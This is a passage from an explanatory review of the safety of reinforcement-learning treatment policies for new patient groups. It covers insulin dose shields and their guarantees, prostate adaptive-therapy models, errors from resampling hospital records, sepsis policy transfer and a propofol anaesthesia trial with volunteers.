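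The sepsis result is better, most likely because that simulator's hidden parameters mostly describe the infection and the patient's surroundings. A treatment that cuts a cytokine signal to a tenth does so in every type of patient. In the diabetes simulator, the hidden parameters change the effect of insulin, so a dose that suits the training patient may be too large for another.

The sepsis policy also receives far more information than the diabetes policy. Its inputs are 21 whole-body measurements, including total tissue damage and infection, which together determine whether the patient counts as healed. The diabetes policy receives readings from one noisy glucose sensor and a record of food, insulin and time.

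Its treatments are also more flexible, since it can raise or lower each of the 12 cytokines by a different amount about every half hour. The diabetes policy cannot remove insulin after giving it, and the simulator allows at most eight doses and seven meals a day.

Chance may also have helped. Two sepsis patients with identical parameters can follow such different courses that one recovers and the other dies. The 3,500 training courses therefore probably included many of the conditions that other types of patient produce. The diabetes policies trained with varied meals, but their one patient always responded to insulin in much the same way.

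Mortality is a less sensitive measure than time in range. A policy that heals patients slowly has the same mortality as one that heals them quickly, but every minute of high or low glucose reduces time in range.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The sepsis policy is also far from clinical use. Petersen and colleagues leave it to future work to find policies that need fewer measurements and act only on cytokines for which drugs exist.

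### How the shield works

To protect unseen patients, Kwon and colleagues add a *shield*, a check during treatment that predicts the effect of a proposed action and discourages it if the prediction is dangerous. The policy itself stays the same. At each decision, the shield works as follows:

1. It fits a prediction model to the patient. A neural network trained on simulated patients supplies several possible glucose curves for the next two hours. The shield finds the weighted sum of these curves that best matches the patient's recent data, much as the 2013 hidden-parameter method estimates a patient's weights.
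2. It checks the present glucose level. Below 60 mg/dL, an emergency rule strongly favours a snack with about 15 grams of carbohydrate and discourages all insulin. From 60 to 80, the shield makes no predictions and leaves the decision to the policy.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every possible meal size. It flags a pair if predicted glucose falls below 80 at any point in the next two hours, or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
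4. It penalises the flagged pairs, and the policy chooses using the adjusted probabilities.

The shield subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% chance and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 cuts the chance of the dangerous dose to about 6%, and a penalty of 10 cuts it to 0.04%.

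Another rule discourages all but the two lowest insulin levels while glucose is between 70 and 180, whatever the model predicts. Kwon and colleagues do not test this rule separately, so some of the shield's benefit may come from giving less insulin rather than from prediction.

### What the shield achieved

The table gives the change in time in range for unseen patients when Kwon and colleagues added the shield.

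| Condition | Mean of eight algorithms | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points | −0.2 (CUP) | +8.1 (PPO-Lag) |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 points | +2.0 (PCPO) | +14.2 (PPO-Lag) |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 points | +0.7 (TRPO-Lag) | +11.8 (CRPO) |

Kwon and colleagues report a mean gain of 6.08 points in type 1 diabetes, but that is roughly the mean for only the six algorithms that the shield helped. The best result was in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where CPO rose from about 82% to 95%. The large gain for CRPO without a pump is less certain because its shielded results have a standard deviation of zero. That would be odd for three separate training runs, so the results may come from only one.

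Even with the shield, PCPO's time in range stayed between 35% and 45%. The shield only changes the probabilities of actions that the policy proposes, so the policy must already be reasonably good for the shield to help.

It also left many low-glucose events, at a rate of 4% to 10% in type 1 diabetes, depending on the algorithm, and as high as 14% in type 2 diabetes without a pump. The paper does not explain exactly how it counts these events, and the rates of lows and highs plus time in range do not add up to 100%. Without a pump, glucose also became more variable under three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly. That is plausible, but all three algorithms also had more highs than before.

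The shield was compared with a simpler one based on fixed rules, similar to safety features in commercial insulin pumps. The rule-based shield withholds insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and requires food below 70. Above 250, it requires insulin unless at least 2 units are still active. The table gives the results for PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes.

| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
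|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules replaced most of the lows with highs. The predictive shield had the higher time in range in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and condition, but the fixed rules left fewer lows in 21. The predictive shield also had the better risk index in almost every combination, so it is probably the better choice overall. A doctor treating someone for whom a single severe low could be fatal might still prefer the fixed rules.

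These results assume that patients follow every recommendation. When simulated patients followed only half of them, the shield's mean gain was 3.2 points, compared with 4.9 in a matching test with full compliance. For each algorithm and level of compliance, Kwon and colleagues reported results for the penalty that gave the highest time in range, so both gains are somewhat optimistic.

### Does the guarantee hold for a new patient?

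Kwon and colleagues prove that the shield prevents low glucose if its predictions are accurate enough. An action passes the shield's check only if predicted glucose stays at or above 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the next two hours. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, true glucose stays at or above 70 for those two hours after an action that passes the check.

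The proof is simple and correct, but its premise has to be true of the new patient. Kwon and colleagues chose the 10 mg/dL margin because it was about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on held-out simulated data. On their test set of unseen patients, the mean errors were much larger:

| Mean prediction error, mg/dL | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
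| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the mean error is larger than the margin. The theorem requires the largest overestimate of glucose in two hours to stay within the margin nearly every time. It sets no limit on underestimates, so the premise could still hold if almost all the errors were underestimates, but Kwon and colleagues report no such pattern. Fitting the model to each patient reduced the mean error by only 1% to 10%, compared with using the same weights for everyone with that type of diabetes.

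A low error rate across many patients would not be enough either, because doses with optimistic predictions are more likely to pass the check. If the model seriously overestimates glucose for 5% of doses and the shield passes only 20% of all doses, up to 25% of the doses that pass could be dangerous.

The guarantee also does not apply when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because the shield is paused there. Kwon and colleagues paused it in this range because small errors made it recommend rescue snacks repeatedly. This leaves the decision to the policy when a low is close or, below 70, has already begun. The simulator blocks insulin below 70, though, which removes the worst choice.

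The theorem also does not cover actions that the shield penalises or never checks. The policy can still choose a penalised dose, because its probability stays above zero. If the shield flags every dose it checks, the unchecked doses become relatively more likely, although the rule against larger doses offsets this while glucose is in range.

Each guarantee also lasts only two hours. The policy makes 288 decisions a day, so if α were 1%, the theorem would allow about three failures a day. The model receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal could invalidate its forecasts. Because of these limits, the case for the shield depends on its test results rather than the theorem.

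### Margins that adapt and limits that hold

A fixed margin is a weakness when some patients are much harder to predict than others. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for robots that adjusts its margin during use. The shield compares its recent predictions with what happened and sets the margin so that only about 2% of errors should exceed it, a method called *conformal prediction*.

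The simulated robots trained with hidden parameters, such as friction and mass, between 0.3 and 1.7, and were then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages dangerous actions, kept violations low and gave up less return than other cautious methods.

Their theorem limits the long-run violation rate to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the share of predictions that miss by more than the margin and ε allows for moments when the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the limit is about 7%. They warn of "false confidence" if users trust such a guarantee when its assumptions fail. The margin widens only after some predictions have been wrong. For children with type 1 diabetes, the margin would probably have to be well above 30 mg/dL, and the shield would then flag many ordinary doses.

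Other glucose controllers block dangerous doses completely. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes one that gives no insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling. The controller by Liu and colleagues checks a dose by predicting glucose for the next 30 minutes. If the dose fails, the controller looks for the largest dose that passes, and gives no insulin if none does.

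In the one adult that Liu and colleagues' controller had not trained on, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.8% of the time with their controller and 10.0% with a conventional feedback controller. Time in range was almost the same, at 88.9% and 89.3% respectively. Liu and colleagues quote the conventional controller's results for a different adult, which makes their controller's advantage look much larger.

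Singh and colleagues' insulin controller does not learn and does not rely on an accurate model of each patient. They assume that four physiological parameters lie within known bounds and that food raises glucose no faster than a known rate. They prove that glucose stays in the safe range for every patient who meets these assumptions if the controller's settings satisfy a list of inequalities.

One inequality requires that, when glucose reaches the lower limit and the pump stops, the body raises glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. For example, with average parameters and a resting glucose of 120 mg/dL, the body raises glucose by 1.4 mg/dL a minute at 70 mg/dL, so the remaining insulin must lower it by less than 1.4 mg/dL a minute.

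This guarantee covers the whole uncertainty set but not patients outside its bounds, and wider bounds make the inequalities harder to satisfy. The proof also applies to a model with only three equations. For a more detailed simulator, Singh and colleagues support the controller's use with tests rather than a proof.

### Learning about a new group without leaving safe treatment

A hospital might also want to improve a policy as it treats a new group. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) start with a cautious policy that is safe for every training task, where a task could be a patient group. Their algorithm then tries the most promising policy from training in a small share of treatment courses. It increases that share if the returns and costs match the predictions from training, and otherwise drops the policy and tries another.

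Every mixture of policies the algorithm uses is provably safe with high probability, but "safe" refers to the average over courses of treatment. Suppose the cautious policy averages 1 point below the safety limit and the new policy averages 9 points above it. Using the new policy in one course out of ten gives an average exactly at the limit, so the mixture counts as safe. In a hospital, one patient in ten would get a dangerous policy for the whole course.

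The proof also assumes that the new group comes from the same distribution as the training groups, and that one policy is safe for all of them with some margin. In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, only standard care is safe for everyone, and it has no margin if safety means doing no worse than standard care. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm only in a small grid world.

Another approach adjusts the program's caution to how much it has learned about the new task. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) estimate the probability of avoiding danger indefinitely from the current state and the program's beliefs about that task. For a patient with diabetes, such a method could rule out a large insulin dose at first and allow it once earlier doses had shown how the patient responds. Their experiments use general benchmarks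 for fast adaptation, so it is unknown how well the method would work for patients.

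## From simulated patients to real ones

Researchers tested all of these shields and controllers in simulation. Justifying a policy's use on a new group also requires the simulator's equations to hold for that group. Simulated patients cannot test this because they follow those equations by design. Records of real patients and careful trials can partly test it.

### Simulated patients from 73 men

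*Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (Browning, Crossley and colleagues, 2026) examined how far a standard tumour model can be trusted to predict the effects of pauses in prostate cancer treatment. It used records from 109 men whose cancer had returned after radiotherapy. The men took hormone-blocking drugs for up to 36 weeks, stopped if their PSA was low enough, and restarted when it rose to about 10 micrograms per litre.

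Of the 85 men with enough measurements, 12 had PSA records that the model could not fit. Browning and colleagues attribute this to faults in the model and left these men out. They warn that using only the remaining 73 may make both the model and treatment with rest periods look better than they are. A simulated population built this way contains only patients the model can fit, so it cannot show how a policy would affect the other 14%.

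The model has sensitive and resistant cells, like the one Xie and colleagues used to train their prostate policy. But a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells only as much as another resistant cell does (α = 1), whereas Xie and colleagues used α = 6. Browning and colleagues estimated a range of plausible parameter values for each man and drew simulated patients from the combined ranges.

AT50 delayed progression in about 95% of the simulated patients who progressed. This is weak evidence that AT50 works in real men, because, as Browning and colleagues point out, the benefit follows from the model's assumptions that the cells compete and that resistant cells grow more slowly.

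Only about 12% of the simulated patients progressed within 100,000 days, or 274 years. In the simulator of Xie and colleagues, continuous treatment delays progression for an average of 16 months. Part of this gap reflects a real difference between patients, because that simulator represents men with metastatic cancer that no longer responds to standard hormone treatment. The studies also define progression differently. Even so, a doctor who used the wrong model for a new group could misjudge whether patients need rest periods. If a man's tumour would never progress on continuous treatment, rest periods give him no extra time before progression and leave his tumour larger.

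A larger tumour may also be more likely to spread. Browning and colleagues modelled this risk as proportional to the tumour's surface area. For one man, AT50 almost certainly delayed progression, but it had only a 27% chance of delaying the first metastasis. That result assumes a high rate of spread, at which a tumour of the maximum size would spread after 100 days on average. At a much lower rate, AT50 might do better on both measures. A simulator that measures only months to progression leaves out this trade-off.

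The study also models PSA errors as persisting over time, which is more realistic than treating them as independent noise. In one simulated example, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months while the tumour remained the same size. Repeating the test would not correct this error, because the next reading would also be too low. In one real patient, PSA kept falling after treatment stopped, although the equations predicted that his tumour was growing. The model attributed the mismatch to a long-lasting PSA error. That may be right, but such a flexible error term can also hide a fault in the equations.

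### A good fit from the wrong equations

Browning and colleagues simulated a tumour in which the drug halves the growth of resistant cells, to show the effect of a hidden fault in a model. They then fitted the usual model, in which the drug does not affect those cells, to the tumour's PSA readings under AT50. The model fitted well, but its predictions for continuous treatment and for a cycle of 100 days on and 100 days off were unreliable.

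The usual model has only one growth rate for resistant cells, so fitting it produces roughly an average:

fitted rate ≈ (share of time on the drug × rate on the drug) + (share of time off × rate off the drug)

For example, the resistant cells might grow by 2% a day off the drug and 1% a day on it. If the patient takes the drug half the time, the fitted rate is 1.5%. On continuous treatment the true rate would be 1%, so the resistant cells would double every 69 days, but the fitted model would predict that they double every 46. It would therefore predict that continuous treatment fails earlier than it really would, which makes rest periods look better than they are.

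Xie and colleagues also assume that the drug has no effect on resistant cells. If that is wrong, their harm rates could be too low, because they measure harm against simulated continuous treatment. The error would probably be smaller than in this example, since 15 of the 32 men whose data underlie their simulator took abiraterone continuously.

Changing the parameters would not reveal the fault. The growth rate of resistant cells could differ between simulated patients, but each patient's rate would still be the same on and off the drug. Worst-case training would protect against faster or slower growth, and the policy could get a perfect result in a test on a million such patients. An adversary that changes the growth rate every month could reproduce the missing effect by chance, but its changes would not depend on the drug.

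Even with the right equations, records from one treatment schedule may not predict another. In the usual model, a patient's response to continuous treatment depends on the sensitive cells' growth rate multiplied by the share of growth that the drug leaves. A rate of 3% with half the growth blocked looks the same as a rate of 2% with a quarter blocked, until the patient stops the drug. Browning and colleagues worked out which schedules each kind of record can predict:

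| Records from | No drug | Adaptive treatment | Fixed on-off cycles | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adaptive treatment | Yes | Yes | Not in practice | Not in practice |
| Fixed on-off cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous treatment | No | No | No | Yes |

The row for fixed cycles assumes that the records cover periods with few resistant cells and periods with many. Adaptive treatment, such as AT50, tries to keep resistant cells rare, so its records contain little information about how fast they grow. That information shrinks with the square of their share of the tumour, so a share of 1% gives about a hundredth as much as a share of 10%. A policy that works better therefore leaves less data for predicting what would happen if a doctor changed it.

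### Testing the policy in a different simulator

Researchers can look for such faults by running a policy, without further training, in a simulator with different equations. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier studies tested their prostate treatment policies only in the models used to train them.

The model that Browning and colleagues used would be a demanding test for the policies of Xie and colleagues. Their adversarial training covered values of α from roughly 2 to 18, so it never included equal competition (α = 1). In that case, as with Patient B earlier, resistant cells can keep growing during a rest, so a policy that relies on rests to suppress them might rest the patient too often. The Browning model also includes constant cell death, which no value of α or β can add to the original equations.

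For a fair comparison, both simulators should first reproduce the same patients' records. Researchers would then compare the policy with standard care in each. If the policy does better than standard care in one simulator and worse in the other, researchers can decide what to measure next by finding where the predictions diverge. Here, they would need to measure whether resistant cells grow or shrink during a rest, although doctors cannot easily do this.

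A good result in both simulators would be encouraging but could still be wrong, because the two share some faults. Neither includes new mutations that turn sensitive cells into resistant ones. Both treat the cancer as a single tumour, whereas a patient with several tumours may have resistant cells in one and most of the sensitive cells in another. Both use PSA to track tumour size, but Xie and colleagues note that scans sometimes show progression without a rise in PSA.

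Diabetes simulators have known faults too. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, describe a simulator in which glucose never levels off after a meal but drifts back to a steady resting value. A policy trained in that simulator could learn to wait for glucose to fall when it would not in a real patient. They argue that reinforcement learning is especially likely to exploit such faults because it searches for whatever works best in the simulator. They instead trained their policy on data from people using a commercial insulin system.

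### How the timing of records changes a policy

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied a different kind of fault, which arises when researchers prepare hospital records for training. Doctors measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning programs are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore often divide a record into intervals of, say, four hours, and average the measurements and doses in each. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from records, and 43 had changed the timing in this or a similar way.

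This can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin dose at 10:24. With two-hour intervals, the usual method pairs the insulin given between 10:00 and 12:00 with the average glucose between 8:00 and 10:00. The 10:10 reading falls in the next average, so it appears to come after the extra insulin, and a program could learn that insulin raises glucose.

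Frost and colleagues checked how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found more than 41,000 cases in which a high or low reading led to a matching change in insulin. Even with one-hour intervals, over 70% of these were reversed, because staff usually responded to high glucose within about 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour interval and a 94% chance with four-hour intervals.

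Frost and colleagues then used a version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator to measure the effect on policies. It had 30 virtual patients, with equal numbers of children, adolescents and adults. They used 18 for training, six for choosing when to stop training and six for testing. In place of a doctor, a moderately good policy set a new insulin rate at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They recorded ten million steps of this treatment and made several copies of the data. One kept the original timing, one treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and others were averaged over two or four hours.

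Three algorithms learned from each copy, with 50 training runs apiece. One imitated the simulated doctor, and the other two tried to improve on the doctor's decisions. Frost and colleagues then tested the policies in the simulator for 48 hours at a time.

Both algorithms designed to improve on the doctor did so by a wide margin when trained on records with the original timing. When the records were averaged over four hours, all three algorithms, including the one that imitated the doctor, did worse than the doctor, and their returns were up to 60% lower than with the original timing. The imitating policies trained on averaged records were the most dangerous, as almost all of their test runs ended early because glucose went past the simulator's limits.

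The usual check on past records would not have revealed the problem. Frost and colleagues trained a model on each dataset to predict the policies' returns. For the averaged data, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the doctor's, but the policies actually did no better than the doctor or did worse. The check was fairly accurate for the two improving algorithms when the records kept their original timing.

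The size of the effect may differ in a hospital, where doctors return sooner when a patient gets worse. In the simulator, the time until the next decision was random. The test patients also came from the same equations as the training patients, so the study does not test transfer to a new group. But it does show that a policy can fail even when the patients and their physiology stay the same.

Policies trained in a simulator can have a similar weakness. The prostate simulator assumes a visit every 28 days, and the HIV simulator assumes a decision every five days. Patients in a new group might find their clinic harder to reach or miss more appointments. Varying the time between simulated visits would be an easy way to check whether a policy remains safe for them.

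### Evidence from other hospitals

Testing a policy on another hospital's records exposes it to real differences between patients without putting anyone at risk. In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020) did this with a sepsis policy for intensive care, using hospital data from both sides of the Atlantic. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy developed for intensive care, could be used in the emergency department, where treatment starts earlier and it was unclear whether the available data would be adequate.

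These test a policy for a new population better than more patients from the original hospital would. But they still rely on records of what other doctors did. Frost and colleagues also list both policies among sepsis work that averages records over four-hour periods.

Evaluating a new policy from past records is least reliable for groups with few patients in those records. Suppose a hospital has records of 5,000 patients with ten treatment decisions each, and at every decision there is a 70% chance that the doctor did what the new policy recommends. About 141 patients would have been treated as the policy recommends from start to finish. In a group that makes up 2% of the records, there would be only about three such patients. If doctors treated that group differently and agreed with the policy half the time, the expected number would fall to 0.1.

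Some methods, including the one that Frost and colleagues used, do not need patients who followed the whole policy. They estimate the value of each decision and combine the estimates. But with so few patients from the rare group, the model has to rely on data from other patients. Its estimate for the rare group may then mostly reflect how the common group responds, which is most misleading when the two groups respond differently.

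Doctors also act on things they do not write down. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, gives a doctor's overall impression of the patient as an example. It adds that changes in medical practice can make an old estimate wrong, and concludes that most recommendations learned from records should be treated as hypotheses. That seems especially right for a new group, because doctors may have treated its few members unusually for reasons missing from the record.

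### Anaesthesia in fifteen volunteers

Few learned policies have been used to treat people. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three included a prospective human trial, two used a simulator and 45 relied on past records alone. An earlier study, whose policy was not learned from records, is more useful here because it took that policy from a simulator to real people.

Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, trained a policy to control propofol, a drug that makes patients unconscious. The policy's input was the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 calculated from brain activity, where 100 means fully awake. Every five seconds the policy chose one of 15 infusion rates, and its reward fell in proportion to the index's distance from a target.

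Moore and colleagues trained the policy on a single virtual patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg. They varied only the speed at which propofol reached his brain, by up to 25% either way. Training took 50 million simulated sessions, equivalent to almost 8,000 years of anaesthesia. They then tested the policy on 1,000 virtual patients who differed in age, sex, weight and sensitivity to the drug. The tests also simulated surgical pain and noisy readings.

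After the policy met targets set in advance and an ethics board approved the study, it controlled propofol for 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26 in an operating room at Stanford. They did not have surgery, but received a painful electrical stimulus to imitate it. The table gives median results, and those for the volunteers come from the individual figures.

| | Time within 5 points of target | Typical error, in points |
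|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated patients | 82% | 2.8 |
| Volunteers, target of 60 | 89% | 3.7 |
| Volunteers, target of 40 (deeper) | 67% | 5.4 |
| Volunteers, both targets | 76% | 4.6 |

Moore and colleagues aimed to stay within five points of the target at least 80% of the time. Their summary reports 85.5% for the volunteers, but the median of the individual results is 76%, which falls short of the goal. Control was still reasonably good, though worse than the simulation had predicted.

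The drug model often predicted the volunteers' responses badly, because some were more sensitive than expected and others less. The policy still worked because it responded to the measured index rather than to the model's prediction. With a fast-acting drug and a reading every five seconds, it could correct a poor dose within minutes. A prostate policy that receives one PSA reading a month has far fewer chances to correct the same kind of error.

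Natural sleep, which the simulator left out, also seems to have caused trouble. None of the 1,000 simulated patients could fall asleep naturally, whatever their parameters. When eight volunteers went from the deeper target to the lighter one, the policy correctly stopped the drug so that they would begin to wake, but five of them apparently fell into natural sleep, and their index stayed low. In one case, after ten minutes without propofol, staff had to speak to the volunteer and shake his or her shoulder.

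This did little harm because the policy responded to a low reading by withholding the drug. A missing mechanism that raised the reading could be more dangerous. For example, electrical activity from facial muscles can raise the reading, and a policy that mistook this for waking would give more propofol to someone who was already unconscious.

The volunteers were also fairly similar to the people whose data went into the simulator. Its model of the drug's effect came from an earlier study of 18 young, healthy volunteers. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and say the models describe critically ill and severely obese patients poorly. The study therefore shows that a policy can transfer from one simulated man to similar real people, but not that it is safe for a new group.

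Other propofol controllers have gone as far as randomised trials. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three centres to automatic or manual adjustment of the dose. Hua, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, ran a trial in young children. Neither team presents its controller as reinforcement learning, but the trial in children is a good precedent because it tested automatic control in the new age group instead of relying on results from adults.

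### Trials of insulin dosing and adaptive cancer treatment

The three human trials in the review by Frost and colleagues covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. The 2023 insulin trial was a proof of concept, so it can show that a learned policy is workable in people but provides little evidence about rare harms or new patient groups.

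Unlike the propofol policy, the insulin policy of Beolet and colleagues learned from real people, but Frost and colleagues list it as one of the two policies tested in a simulator. Any fault in that simulator could affect the test result, though not the training data.

For prostate cancer, the trials so far support the idea of rest periods rather than any learned policy. The pilot study by Zhang and colleagues used AT50, a fixed rule, in metastatic cancer that had become resistant to standard hormone treatment. Gallaher and Anderson describe another trial in men whose cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Six of the 16 men, fewer than half, had progressed, so the median time to progression was still unknown. Comparing the two results directly cannot show which group benefits more, because the second group has less advanced disease and would be expected to last longer before progressing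 on any treatment.

Browning and colleagues expect results in 2027 from the first fully randomised trial of adaptive treatment. They also describe a randomised trial in ovarian cancer, in which doctors adjust the dose of carboplatin according to CA125, another tumour marker in the blood. These trials could show whether adaptive treatment works better than standard treatment on average, but a learned policy with different rest periods would need its own trial.

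Doctors may eventually be able to predict which patients will do well on adaptive therapy. In *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026) developed scores based on a patient's PSA during the first cycle of treatment. According to LabMedica's *Mathematical biomarkers use routine blood tests to guide adaptive prostate cancer therapy* (2026), one score was strongly associated with time to progression in 40 men who still responded well to hormone treatment and in 13 whose cancer had progressed despite it.

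The score worked in two groups, which is encouraging. But a man who does well on adaptive treatment might do just as well on continuous treatment, so predicting his time to progression is not enough to choose between them. A randomised trial could test whether the score can guide that choice by checking whether the difference between the treatments is larger in men with high scores.

### What regulators accept

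Frost and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin controllers. This lets developers reach human trials sooner, but they still have to run them. The FDA's acceptance of the simulator also does not show that a controller is safe for any particular group.

Calling a simulator "FDA-approved", as Frost and colleagues do, can therefore be too reassuring. They used a published copy with 30 of the 300 virtual patients and added irregular decision times. These changes are sensible for their experiment, but acceptance of the original simulator does not show that a changed version predicts real patients equally well.

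A policy that keeps learning is harder to approve than a fixed one. Moore and colleagues kept theirs fixed during the study because this made its safety easier to argue to the ethics board, and they expected regulators to demand less of it too. But a fixed policy cannot improve as evidence about a new group accumulates, while each update to a learning policy makes the earlier safety tests less relevant. A hospital could compromise by keeping the policy fixed for a set number of patients, then updating and retesting it before treating more.

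### Introducing a policy in stages

A hospital could begin by running the policy in the background while staff treat patients from the new group as usual. The program would record the policy's recommendations and its predictions of what would happen next. This can reveal missing measurements, odd recommendations and wrong predictions about standard care without affecting patients' treatment. It cannot show how patients respond to treatments that the policy recommends but staff would not give.

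Next, the policy could recommend treatments to doctors, who would make the final decision. The sepsis review recommends this arrangement, along with prospective tests that include safety as an outcome before any tool guides treatment. None of the studies above tests how often doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation. This gap is serious for a new group because the doctors may also have little experience with these patients. They can judge a recommendation better if the program shows which measurements led to it and how many similar patients were in its training data.

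When the policy begins to control treatment, dose limits can reduce the harm from its mistakes. The evidence for learned policies with such limits comes mostly from simulations like those of the diabetes shields. Limits also reduce what the hospital learns. If the first patients are limited to half the dose the policy selects, their results do not show that the full dose is safe, so each increase needs a new period of close observation.

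Monitoring should compare patients' readings with the simulator's predictions as well as with a safety limit. In the propofol study, the system continuously calculated the expected index. When the drug had been off for ten minutes, the predicted value was near waking, but the measured value was still about 40. The difference helped staff recognise natural sleep. Pilot sessions before the main study had also shown that the policy could make the index swing up and down, so Moore and colleagues changed how it processed the readings. Both problems became visible only when the policy treated people.

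A stopping rule has to use events that staff can see, because it cannot use the harm rate. For example, a hospital might treat 15 patients and stop if two or more have a severe event, such as dangerously low glucose. This rule stops a policy 96% of the time if it causes such an event in 30% of patients, but only 45% of the time if the rate is 10%. Even if none of the 15 patients has such an event, the true rate could be as high as 18%, by the same 95% limit used earlier for harm rates.

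Stopping rules work best when harm appears quickly, as with propofol or insulin, because the hospital can learn from one patient before treating the next. In prostate cancer, harm takes much longer to appear. If one new patient started on a learned policy each month, about 14 would be on it before the first reached 14.3 months, the median time to progression on continuous abiraterone. The hospital could enrol a small first group and wait, or watch for earlier signs on scans, but a rule based on PSA alone would miss any progression that occurs without a rise in PSA.
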